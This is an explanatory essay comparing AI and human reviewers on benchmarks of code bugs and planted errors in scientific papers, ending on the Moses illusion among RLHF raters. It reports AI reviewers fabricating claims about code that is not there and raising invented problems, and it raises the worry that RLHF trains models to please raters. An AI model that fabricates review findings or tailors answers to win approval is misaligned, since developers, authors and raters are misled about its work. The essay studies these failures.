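Results for AI reviewers depend heavily on what counts as a right answer. Many benchmarks compare an AI's comments with those that people wrote about the same *pull request*, a proposed change with its title and description. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 reviewed 240 pull requests on which people had left 739 comments asking for changes. It raised only 10% of those issues, but it asked for about 2.4 times as many changes as people did, and about 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems. A benchmark that scores agreement with people gives no credit for finding those problems, and it counts a miss even when the AI leaves out a trivial human comment.

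Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built CRBugBench to avoid this. It is a benchmark of 1,000 open-source tasks whose right answers are bugs that people confirmed and fixed. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the change was merged into the program. In the other half, the bug got through, and somebody reported and fixed it later. For these bugs, Yang and colleagues looked up which earlier change had last touched the lines that the fix altered, and had an AI model check that this change had caused the bug. A fix that only adds a missing line leaves nothing to look up, so bugs caused by missing code are probably underrepresented.

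The tasks come from 98 projects, and the median change is 189 lines long. An *agent*, here a language model that can open files, search the project and run programs, gets the whole project as it stood at the time, without being told that there is a bug. It lists its comments with the most serious first, and three AI models vote on whether any comment describes the known bug. Yang and colleagues checked 40 of the bugs by hand, and 37 were real defects that a reviewer could have found, so even a perfect reviewer would probably score a little below 100%.

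The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those that had got past them. A review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, had caught 47.7%. The table averages the results for the two kinds of bug:

| Model | Comments per review | Caught by first comment | Caught by first five |
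|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |

Part of Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.6 comes from writing more comments. Opus 4.6 usually stopped after two of the five comments it was allowed, while Opus 5 used all five. When only first comments are counted, Opus 5's lead shrinks from 24 percentage points to 6. In signal detection terms, Opus 5 has a lower threshold for reporting a flaw and probably also a higher sensitivity.

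Yang and colleagues also ran the agents with a prompt that asked for more comprehensive findings. Opus 4.8 then wrote 4.7 comments per review instead of 2.8, and its hit rate rose from 58% to 64%. That closed somewhat less than half of its gap to Opus 5, which still wrote more comments. Much of the remaining gap may be due to Opus 5 finding bugs that Opus 4.8 didn't detect.

Yang and colleagues write that people alone caught 50% of the bugs, but that figure follows from how they built the benchmark, with 500 tasks of each kind. They did find roughly equal numbers of both kinds while collecting the bugs, so the figure may not be far off for these projects. It still leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

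### Bugs that the diff does not show

The bug was visible in the diff itself in only 46% of the open-source tasks. The others required knowing the project, looking at other files or running the program. Earlier studies cited by Yang and colleagues found that human inspectors do substantially worse on such *delocalised* defects, and agents do too. Yang and colleagues estimated that, with other features of the change held constant, an agent's odds of catching a bug (hits divided by misses) were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff. An agent that catches half of the hidden bugs would therefore catch 72% of the visible ones.

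Other features also mattered:

| Feature | Odds of catching the bug, multiplied by | A 70% hit rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Diff larger by one standard deviation, on a logarithmic scale | 0.59 | 58% |
| Change meant to fix another bug | 0.52 | 55% |
| High-severity bug | 1.91 | 82% |

Yang and colleagues suspect that agents reviewing a fix focus more on whether it works than on what else it breaks. The Debian change was such a fix and did its damage outside the diff, though its small size and the severity of the flaw would have helped an agent catch it. These are associations, not proven causes. An AI model also judged which bugs were visible, and in a sample it agreed with human judges substantially but far from perfectly.

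Agents did up to 25.5% worse on the 800 proprietary tasks, which come from two very large code collections at one company. Only 23% of the bugs in these tasks were visible in the diff, but that explains just a fifth of the gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents lack the specialist knowledge such code requires. Another possible reason is that the open-source projects, and in many cases the repairs, had been public for years, so models may have seen them in training. If so, the open-source results overstate how well agents would review new code. Either way, a company can't assume that the 71.9% figure will apply to its own code.

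When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. The six strongest models inspected that file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 commented on the file in 91.9% of runs and identified the bug in 75%. Similarly, some of the students in the eye-tracking experiment on visual search looked straight at the target and answered "absent".

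Agents seldom ran the program. Reading and searching took up 75% of their steps, and running code about 8%. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its steps and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Running code sometimes helped. In one task from yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the changed code on some of them and found that it worked on only two of nine livestream pages. In another task, it built a small test project to prove that a necessary file was missing from the finished product, which reading the existing code could not have settled.

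Agents also accepted descriptions and code without checking them. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a condition that didn't do what it was supposed to do, because the description of the change and a comment in the code both stated the intended behavior. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the defective line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. Ulf made a similar mistake when he approved a change he may never have looked up.

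### More hits, at a price

Developers can try to raise the hit rate in several ways, and Yang and colleagues measured the cost of each. Prompting for more comprehensive findings was the cheapest, and it raised the hit rate by up to 5.8 percentage points at 1.10 times the cost. It had almost no effect on Opus 5, which was already thorough.

Giving a model more time to reason had a larger effect. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, rose from about 36% at its lowest reasoning setting to 57% at its highest, at 23 times the cost. Running several agents was less cost-effective. On average, the setups that combined agents gained 2.8 points for 3.7 times the cost. The best of them pooled five independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol and gained 4.7 points for about 5.5 times the cost. Pooling should have helped far more if the five reviews had missed bugs independently, so copies of one model probably miss many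 of the same bugs. Mixing three different models did no better than using three copies of one.

In one setup, an agent assigned parts of the search to helpers. This setup caught 6 percentage points more of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, but almost 4 points fewer of those that people had found. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. It could be noise, or the helpers may be good at tracing a problem into distant files but bad at noticing problems in plain view.

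### The comments that were wrong

CRBugBench measures how often agents find known bugs, not how often they raise false alarms. Every task contains a bug, so agents are never tested on bug-free changes, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match the known bug were right. For Opus 5, roughly one comment in seven matched the known bug when people had found it before merging, and one in ten when they hadn't. The rest may include real problems, matters of taste and mistakes, in unknown proportions.

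Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, sorted the other comments as well. Their benchmark also traces known bugs back to the changes that introduced them, and an AI judge labels each comment as a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise, meaning that it is wrong, irrelevant or trivial. Two models reviewed 174 changes, first in a single pass and then with *Reflexion*, a method in which the model goes back over its own review and looks for bugs it missed. The numbers of comments below follow from the percentages that Pereira and colleagues report:

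| Reviewer | Bugs found, of 174 | Comments | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 47 | about 1,320 | about 220 |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 57 | about 1,120 | about 380 |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 32 | about 910 | about 230 |
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 48 | about 1,500 | about 790 |

On a second look, GPT-5.2 found ten more bugs but also made about 160 more useless comments, or 16 for every extra bug. The smaller model made about 35. Pereira and colleagues suspect that a small model has trouble answering that there is nothing more to report. Whether 16 is too many depends on the program. It would be well worth it for a library like OpenSSL, but a nuisance for a website's colour scheme, and developers who see too many useless comments may stop reading them.

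Pereira and colleagues report precision between 3% and 5%, which looks much worse than it is because they count every comment that isn't about the one known bug as an error. By their broader measure, which also counts valid suggestions, 84% of GPT-5.2's single-pass comments were useful. That measure is generous, since valid suggestions include remarks about style.

Other models fabricated more in *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), which gave eight of them 100 pull requests and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. None raised more than 31% of the human reviewers' issues. Depending on the model, an AI judge classed 19% to 42% of the comments as fabricated, meaning they made false claims or referred to code that wasn't there. GPT-4o fabricated least but found few of the human reviewers' issues. Llama 3.3 70B fabricated most and found no more of them than GPT-4o did, so the two models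 don't differ just in how readily they flag a problem.

Kumar also found that models scored worse when given extra material about the surrounding code, and advises developers to show AI reviewers only the diff. That would not have helped with the Debian flaw, which the diff alone could not reveal. The advice probably doesn't apply to agents. Kumar's models each answered a single prompt of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), with contents someone else had chosen. The agents in CRBugBench chose which files to open and typically processed more than a million tokens per review. Kumar's score also combines hits with penalties for fabrication and repetition, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer hits.

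We can't calculate d′ from any of these three benchmarks, because that would require the same agents to review changes known to be sound. The models in them also differ too much in age and ability for a developer to combine the hit rate from one benchmark with the false-alarm rate from another. The agents were general-purpose models working from a prompt, whereas OpenAI trained CriticGPT on bugs that people had planted.

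### When people read the AI's review

Counting the bugs that either people or Opus 5 found gives a combined hit rate of 82.1%. People caught all of the first 500 bugs by definition, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other 500. Yang and colleagues take the combined rate as a sign of what people and agents could achieve together, but that assumes people who have an AI's review in front of them still find everything they would have found without it.

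Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested something close to that assumption. They had 29 expert developers review code under different conditions, including entirely by hand and starting from a review by ChatGPT. The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. They reported more low-severity issues than in manual reviews, but no more high-severity ones. They didn't save any time and weren't more confident in the result. ChatGPT's review also drew their attention to the places it commented on.

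With 29 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement, and the ChatGPT of 2024 was a much weaker reviewer than Opus 5. A better AI would report more serious bugs for people to keep. The shift of attention is harder to dismiss because it could get worse as the AI improves. A developer who has learned that the AI's comments are usually right has less reason to check the code it didn't comment on, which is where the remaining bugs are.

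Results in industry are also mixed. Yang and colleagues cite a study of 4,335 industry pull requests in which developers acted on many of the automated comments, but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant and took longer on average to finish a pull request. Human reviewers could write their own review before they see the AI's. This would preserve more of the independence that the 82.1% depends on, but would give up any time the AI might have saved.

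Yang and colleagues conclude that agents aren't ready to review software without people, except for narrow, low-consequence changes. They also recommend giving small, uniform changes to cheaper agents to save money. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, since agents miss more in large diffs. But someone has to decide beforehand which changes are low-consequence, and will often judge by size and description. The Debian change disabled only two lines, to silence a warning, so by that standard it would have gone to the cheapest reviewer available.

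## Scientific papers with planted errors: human and AI referees

Scientific journals, like software projects, rely on reviewers to catch errors, but they have fewer other safeguards. An editor sends a submitted paper to two or three researchers in the field, called *referees* or peer reviewers, who comment on it and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. They usually have only the text. They can't rerun the experiment, and no automatic test will fail if the analysis is wrong. In the 1990s medical journals began planting errors in papers to see what their referees would catch, and researchers now use the same method on AI models.

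### What referees report

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three papers to 607 referees of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each paper. Referees reported an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the nine. They reported biased randomisation most often. In a trial with this error, something other than chance influences which patients get the treatment, so the two groups may differ before the treatment starts.

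After the first paper, two groups of referees received short training, one from a self-study package and the other in person. On the second paper, they reported an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for an untrained group. The trained referees were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% and 84%, against 76%), so the training may have made them harsher as well as better at finding errors. Six months later, their advantage in finding errors was no longer apparent. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled this trial with three others and found no effect of training on the quality of referees' reports, although the trials' results were inconsistent and the estimate was imprecise.

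Two experiments from 1998 had given similar results. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, and 221 referees sent in reports. The typical referee mentioned two of the eight, 16% mentioned none, and nobody mentioned more than five. Hiding the authors' names from referees, or asking referees to sign their reports, made no clear difference. William Baxt and colleagues wrote a fictitious paper for 203 referees of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. These referees overlooked about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% missed that the results did not support the conclusions.

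### Stopping at a fatal flaw

Referees may notice more than they write down. In letters to *Times Higher Education*, Greenhalgh and Wells criticise a former *BMJ* editor who had cited the eight-error experiment as evidence that peer review doesn't work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor at Oxford, was one of the referees and didn't know it was an experiment. As she recalls, she told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a longer list, which the editors never requested. She is sure that many other referees did the same, and on her account some of the errors the experiment counted as missed were ones that referees hadn't bothered to list.

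That is probably not the main reason for the low counts. If it were, referees who didn't reject the paper should have reported more errors than those who did, because authors need to know everything that is wrong with a paper they are going to revise. Schroter and colleagues found the opposite. More than 60% of the referees who rejected the papers mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of the others. In Baxt's experiment, referees who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, those who recommended revision 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance 17%.

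Greenhalgh's objection partly holds. Referees reject papers because they find errors, so those who rejected would report more errors even if many of them stopped early. Most referees rejected the *BMJ*'s second paper, and the error counts from those referees are best read as minimums. But early stopping can't explain why the other referees reported so few errors. It also doesn't explain why up to 40% of those who rejected the paper left out the biased randomisation, which almost anyone would put on a short list of fatal flaws in a trial.

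### Discrepancies that nobody planted

Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave readers little reason to stop searching early. They gave 260 people a published report on stem cell treatment for heart failure, the STAR-heart study, and asked them to search its tables and figures for *discrepancies*, meaning statements that cannot both be true. The report had passed peer review and, after critics complained, a second statistical review. It contained at least 39 discrepancies, none of them planted. One table gave 18.1% as a share of 200 patients, which would be 36.2 people. Another stated that a measure of oxygen uptake had changed by −29.3 when it had gone from 1,546 to 1,539.

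The readers caught 4.7% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. The most noticeable discrepancy was a large difference between the two patient groups before treatment, and 82% of readers missed it. Nobody realised that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale that runs from 1 to 4.

Half of the readers were medical students, and the median reading time was 20 minutes, so this is a poor estimate of what an expert referee would catch. But experience helped only a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5%. How people used the time may matter more. When Cole and colleagues asked them afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the first two tables. Many had compared the treatment groups or thought about the conclusions, as people normally do with a table of results.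 Reading a table that way means taking the numbers as given, much as the AI code reviewers did with the description of a change.

### A list of what should be there

Referees can compare 1,546 with 1,539 because both numbers are on the page, but an omission leaves them nothing to compare. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, 2019) tested COBPeer, a tool for finding omissions. COBPeer takes eight of the most important topics in CONSORT, a standard list of what the report of a randomised trial must contain, and breaks them into short questions about whether a particular fact is in the paper. For a ninth topic, the user compares the trial's main outcome with the one the researchers registered in advance, because switching outcomes after seeing the data can make a failed treatment look successful.

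The users were 119 early-career researchers, mostly doctors, who had never refereed a trial. After an online training module, each used COBPeer on one of 119 manuscripts that had gone to medical journals. Chauvin and colleagues compared their answers with the reports that the journals' own referees had written earlier, and took the judgment of two experienced reviewers as correct. The study was not a randomised trial of the tool. The d′ values below follow from its hit and false alarm rates:

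| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information, journal referees | 20% | 23% | −0.1 |
| Missing information, COBPeer users | 86% | 39% | 1.3 |
| Switched outcome, journal referees | 11% | 2% | 0.8 |
| Switched outcome, COBPeer users | 61% | 23% | 1.0 |

The journal referees had no measurable sensitivity to missing information. They complained about a topic as often when the paper covered it adequately as when it didn't. On average, they judged 5.03 of the nine topics per manuscript correctly, while a referee who never complained would have judged 5.46 correctly. COBPeer users averaged 6.39, so for missing information the tool raised sensitivity as well as lowering the threshold for complaining. For switched outcomes, the tool may have changed almost nothing but the threshold, though this is uncertain because the journal referees' d′ is based on four hits and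 two false alarms.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the journal referees, because nobody had asked them to check completeness and they had to review the rest of the paper too. A referee who asks for more detail on an adequately reported topic also isn't necessarily mistaken. But the comparison helps the journal referees in one way, since their figures combine the reports of 2.5 referees per manuscript, while each COBPeer user worked alone.

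COBPeer worked best where the question had a definite answer. Its users caught 89% of the manuscripts with incomplete trial registration and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. For side effects and other harms, they caught 97% of the inadequate reports but also flagged 92% of the adequate ones. The tool counts a topic as incomplete if any of its questions gets a "no", so it flags topics with many or vague questions nearly every time.

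In the code review experiments, by contrast, checklists added little to a simple instruction to look for security problems, or to reviewers' own methods. COBPeer's users had training and a single task as well as a checklist, so the study doesn't show how much the checklist contributed. But there is reason to expect a checklist to help more here, because someone looking for a missing fact first has to think of it, and the list does that for them. The developers already had the vulnerable code in front of them and only needed to pay attention to it.

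### AI referees on 357 planted errors

AI models can referee a paper in minutes, and journals and conferences have started to use them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Íñigo Zubeldia and colleagues had language models plant errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all too new for the AI referees to have seen in training. There were four types of error. Citation errors misrepresent another paper, numerical errors make numbers inconsistent, mathematical errors make an equation wrong, and "general" errors include contradictions between sections. Each type came in three severities, labeled subtle, clear and blatant. Each paper received 12 errors, except one that had too few equations, for a total of 357. The errors were spread across copies of each paper, with at most four per copy, and a panel of three AI judges decided which of them each review had mentioned.

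Some of the referees were single models that read the paper once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also run programs and fetch other papers. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, sends each type of error to a separate module and uses models from three companies. Some referees got a one-sentence request for a referee report and others got 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of planted errors they caught, by type for the astrophysics papers and overall for both fields:

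| Referee | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 11% | 58% | 45% | 36% | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 21% | 79% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% | 64% |
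| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 77% |

With only 15 papers per field, most of these figures could be off by six points or more in either direction, and the figures for single types by even more. The differences between models are much larger than these margins. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

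Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 25 percentage points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, so it could evidently find many errors that it didn't look for when asked for a plain review. The Chromium and security experiments suggest the same of human code reviewers. The instructions didn't need to be long, since a concise version took GPT-5.5 to 69% in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning, within two points of Skepthical in both fields. That makes a complicated system with many modules hard to justify, at least on hit rates alone.

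Two small open models that other researchers had trained for reviewing caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 real conference reviews. Its small size partly explains the result, but its training data may also have contributed. If human referees seldom report these kinds of errors, a model can imitate their reviews very well without learning to check for errors.

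### Subtle errors and trivial ones

Skepthical, Claude Code and GPT-5.5, the last two with detailed instructions, caught between 57% and 73% of the errors labelled subtle. In most of these errors both the change and the consequence are small, so the rates don't measure how well the systems catch small flaws with large consequences. A subtle general error may be a typo, a subtle numerical error may be a figure that differs in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, and a subtle mathematical error is a wrong sign on a term that hardly affects the result. Missing such errors does little harm, and a busy human referee might ignore them on purpose.

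Many small but decisive flaws would fall into the higher severity grades. The "clear" mathematical errors include a swapped operator, a one-character change that can make a result wrong. The most severe citation errors reverse another paper's conclusion, which may take a single "not". The severity scale therefore measures how bad an error is more than how hard it is to notice. Hit rates rose with severity for nearly every referee, which is reassuring. But there is no separate figure for errors that were both severe and nearly invisible, and getting one would require sorting the planted errors again by size of edit.

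### Fetching the source and running the numbers

Checking a citation properly requires reading the cited paper, which Skepthical must do for every important claim that rests on a reference. In astrophysics, it caught 47% of the citation errors, 20 percentage points more than any other referee. Claude Code had access to the same archive but never fetched a paper, so access evidently helped little unless the system required the model to use it.

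The advantage disappeared in machine learning, where Skepthical caught 53% of the citation errors and three referees that retrieved nothing caught 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know this literature well enough to recognise many errors from memory. General knowledge of the field could expose 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper, compared with four in astrophysics. Journals publish many papers in fields that the models know less well, where retrieval should matter more.

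Running code also helped in astrophysics. With Claude Opus 4.7 and the same detailed instructions, Claude Code caught 91% of the numerical errors and 71% of the mathematical errors, while a single call to the model caught 79% and 55%. The machine-learning papers had fewer equations and figures to check, and the differences there were small enough to be due to chance.

Claude Code used these tools only when its instructions were detailed. It then wrote and ran 21 longer Python scripts across the astrophysics papers. With the one-sentence request, it ran none. It read each paper and replied, catching 29% of the errors, compared with 37% for a single call to the same model with the same request. The code-reviewing agents also rarely ran the program they were reviewing.

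### How many of the complaints were false

To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues also had every referee review the papers without planted errors. Their "false-positive rate" is the share of a referee's complaints that the adjudicators judged clearly false. This is close to one minus precision, and differs from the false alarm rate defined earlier. In astrophysics, every referee except the two small open models had a rate below 9%. In machine learning, the three single models with detailed instructions did worse, at 11.5% to 22.7%. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and the adjudicators judged three of these complaints clearly false.

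The share of complaints that are false can rise even when their number falls. Detailed instructions cut GPT-5.5's complaints about the machine-learning papers from 131 to 69, and its false ones from 12 to 9. The false share rose from 9% to 13% because most of the complaints that disappeared had been sound general remarks.

Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. The adjudicators rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of the general complaints, and mathematics accounted for half of the false complaints. An equation that looks wrong may follow from a convention stated ten pages earlier. General complaints may also be rejected less often because a remark that the discussion overstates the results is much harder to prove false than a claim that a sign is wrong.

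Skepthical's low rate should be read with some caution because the adjudicators used Skepthical's own mathematics module to check mathematical complaints. A complaint that has already passed through that module is likely to pass again, whether or not it is right. The unaltered papers also had natural flaws, and the adjudicators confirmed some of the complaints as real.

### Pooling different referees

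Since Skepthical combines models from three companies, some of its lead may come from their missing different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, measured how much such a combination can add. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and to two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. An AI judge then matched their comments with the planted errors. These are some of the results:

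| Referee | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The best referee caught 71 errors. All the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial services brought the total to 93. Refine.ink caught the most errors that the best model had missed, but it cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so a second referee is useful only if it misses different errors from the first.

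People also differ in what they notice. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists independently searched 100 trial reports, and a senior scientist then reviewed the results. They agreed on 479 discrepancies, of which 62% were found by just one of the three scientists and 14% by all three. On average each scientist caught 46%, and the three together caught 93%. As usual with natural flaws, these hit rates are probably too high.

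For code, mixing three different models worked no better than using three copies of one. The difference may come from the scoring. The main score for code reviewers counted only the first five comments, while Litvak counted a hit anywhere in the pool. That pool held about 3,640 comments from the eleven systems on his leaderboard, or 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. He didn't measure how many were wrong, but mentions that models often raise illogical or invented problems. An author would need a good way to merge and rank the comments to make use of the 93 hits.

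The number of comments alone doesn't explain the hits. With high reasoning, GPT-5.5 wrote 192 fewer comments and caught five more errors. Litvak warns against reading much into a gap of a few errors, but there is no sign that the extra hits came from a lower threshold for commenting, since that would have produced more comments.

### The seven errors that everyone missed

If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100, given their hit rates. Seven errors escaped all eleven, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. In one case he removed the authors' statement that they had registered the study in advance and reported every measure, experimental condition and exclusion. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published only the one that worked.

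*AbsenceBench* (2025), by Harvey Fu and colleagues, tests only whether language models can find omissions. The researchers removed pieces from poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer programs, then gave models the original and the shortened version together and asked what was missing. A program that compares the two line by line would make no mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that combines hit rate and precision, on texts of only about 5,000 tokens.

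Fu and colleagues trace the problem to *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model interprets each word using the other words in the text, weighted by how relevant they appear to be. Attention works well for finding an odd sentence in a long document, because the model can give that sentence more weight, but a deleted sentence leaves nothing to give weight to. When the researchers put a placeholder where each missing piece had been, the models did considerably better.

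Litvak's referees had a harder task than the models in *AbsenceBench* because they saw only the shortened paper. They had to know what a psychology paper should contain and notice what was missing. A *BMJ*-style referee faces the same problem with a trial report, as did anyone who read the code for Debian's random number generator after the maintainer disabled the line. COBPeer's questions act rather like the placeholders, because each points the reader to a specific place where something may be missing. A similar list might help AI referees, but it would cover only the omissions its writers thought of.

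Some of the seven may not really be errors. Many respectable papers never say that the authors reported every measure, and deleting that assurance doesn't make any remaining sentence false. Litvak thinks a careful referee would ask about it, which is reasonable, but an AI referee that asked this of every paper would annoy many authors. He also didn't check all 100 errors by hand, so a few labels may be wrong. Even with some doubtful labels, it would be odd for all seven to be omissions rather than altered statements unless omissions were harder to catch.

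### Errors of reasoning

A paper can also draw conclusions that don't follow from its results, even when every number and citation is correct. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2026), Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych altered a finding, result or conclusion in each paper so that the argument no longer held together, then compared AI reviews of the original and altered versions. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. This comparison is a stricter test than counting how many planted flaws the reviews mention, because a referee that complains about overstated conclusions in every paper would catch some flaws by luck, but its reviews would not differ between versions.

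In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested a new AI referee on 115 of the altered papers. ProReviewer reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and the evidence for each. It uses the log to decide what to read next, and every criticism in its final review must cite a log entry. ProReviewer reported 27% of the planted errors. The best of the six other systems reported 21%, although it ran on a model about fifty times larger.

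Two of the other systems had learned by imitating examples, and they reported 2% and 5%. They had the same underlying model and training papers as ProReviewer, so small size can't be the whole reason that specialised reviewers do badly. ProReviewer had further training in which another model rewarded technical depth and references to specific content.

ProReviewer had recorded some of the missed errors in its log but left them out of the review. Someone evaluating only the finished review can't tell whether ProReviewer omitted an error or failed to detect it. A developer could address the omissions simply by showing the log to the editor. Human referees like Greenhalgh also leave out some of what they find.

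In side-by-side comparisons, experienced reviewers still preferred ProReviewer's reviews to every alternative for depth, usefulness and grounding in the paper, but the papers were ordinary ones with no planted errors. A review can evidently be specific, well organised and helpful even though its author, human or machine, would miss nearly three quarters of the broken arguments. Anyone who chooses an AI referee by how good its reviews look is again judging surface qualities, which don't show how many errors it would catch.

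### Why the human and AI figures don't compare

None of these experiments gave the same papers to human and AI referees, so the *BMJ* referees' 30% and the 71% of Litvak's best model do not show that AI is now more than twice as good. The *BMJ* papers had flaws in the design of medical trials, which a referee has to recognise from knowledge of how trials go wrong. Many of the errors in the AI experiments were inconsistencies that can be found by comparing two passages, which a computer can do many times without losing accuracy through fatigue.

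Whoever plants the errors also decides how hard they are to find. The models caught nearly all of Litvak's first set, and he revised it several times until they no longer did. Litvak notes that *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), by Dang Nguyen and colleagues, got almost the same result as he did, with 71.6% for the best setup across eight fields. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because a different choice of errors could have produced 50% or 90% in either study.

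The two kinds of referee also did different jobs. GPT-5.5 wrote 51 comments per paper to get its 71 hits. A human referee who has decided that a trial is worthless may write only three, and referees in the *BMJ* experiments got no credit for that judgment. AI judges scored the AI referees, counting a hit if a planted error appeared anywhere in the review, even in a fortieth comment that an editor may never read.

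## Human raters judging answers from a model trained on their approval

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even if they know it was Noah. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. People who rate AI answers face a similar problem, because a fluent answer may have one wrong word. RLHF could make this worse, since it trains a model to write what raters approve of.

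### One wrong name

Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated the illusion in 1981. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach's *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020), Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might contain an error. On four questions that did, people still gave answers like "two" 52.3% of the time, although they knew the relevant facts. When people had to mark "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false, the rate fell to 26.5%. The illusion disappeared when the name was Nixon instead of Moses.

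The usual explanation is *partial matching*. Readers check only whether enough of the sentence fits something they know, and "animals", "each kind" and "ark" all fit the story of Noah. Moses is also a male leader from the Bible, so he fits well enough that the reader retrieves "two". People might instead notice the error and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this by telling some people to answer literally and others to overlook small errors. If people noticed the errors, overlooking them should have been harder because it takes an extra step, but it was easier.

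The Noah and Moses versions of a question form a minimal pair, so the results can be expressed as hits and false alarms. In one experiment, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 people 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong word, and told them that some were impossible to answer. Every question included the option "This question can't be answered in this form". People chose it for about a third of the distorted questions and 2% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. Excluding facts that people did not know lowered the rate of "two" answers by only two percentage points.

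Money didn't help much either. In another experiment, students who won or lost 30 cents on every question fell for an average of 8.1 of 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.6 for students without the incentive.

Expertise helps more, but experts still miss errors. In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) asked biology and history graduate students questions containing errors, such as which US state the forty-niners searched for oil (they were after gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the wrong word was in bold and underlined. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz found that people caught more errors when the print was hard to read. Those readers also gave fewer correct answers to a question with no error, so the print may have made them quicker to suspect one. *Memory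 and the Moses illusion* reports that people catch distorted questions more often when such questions are common, as with targets in baggage searches.

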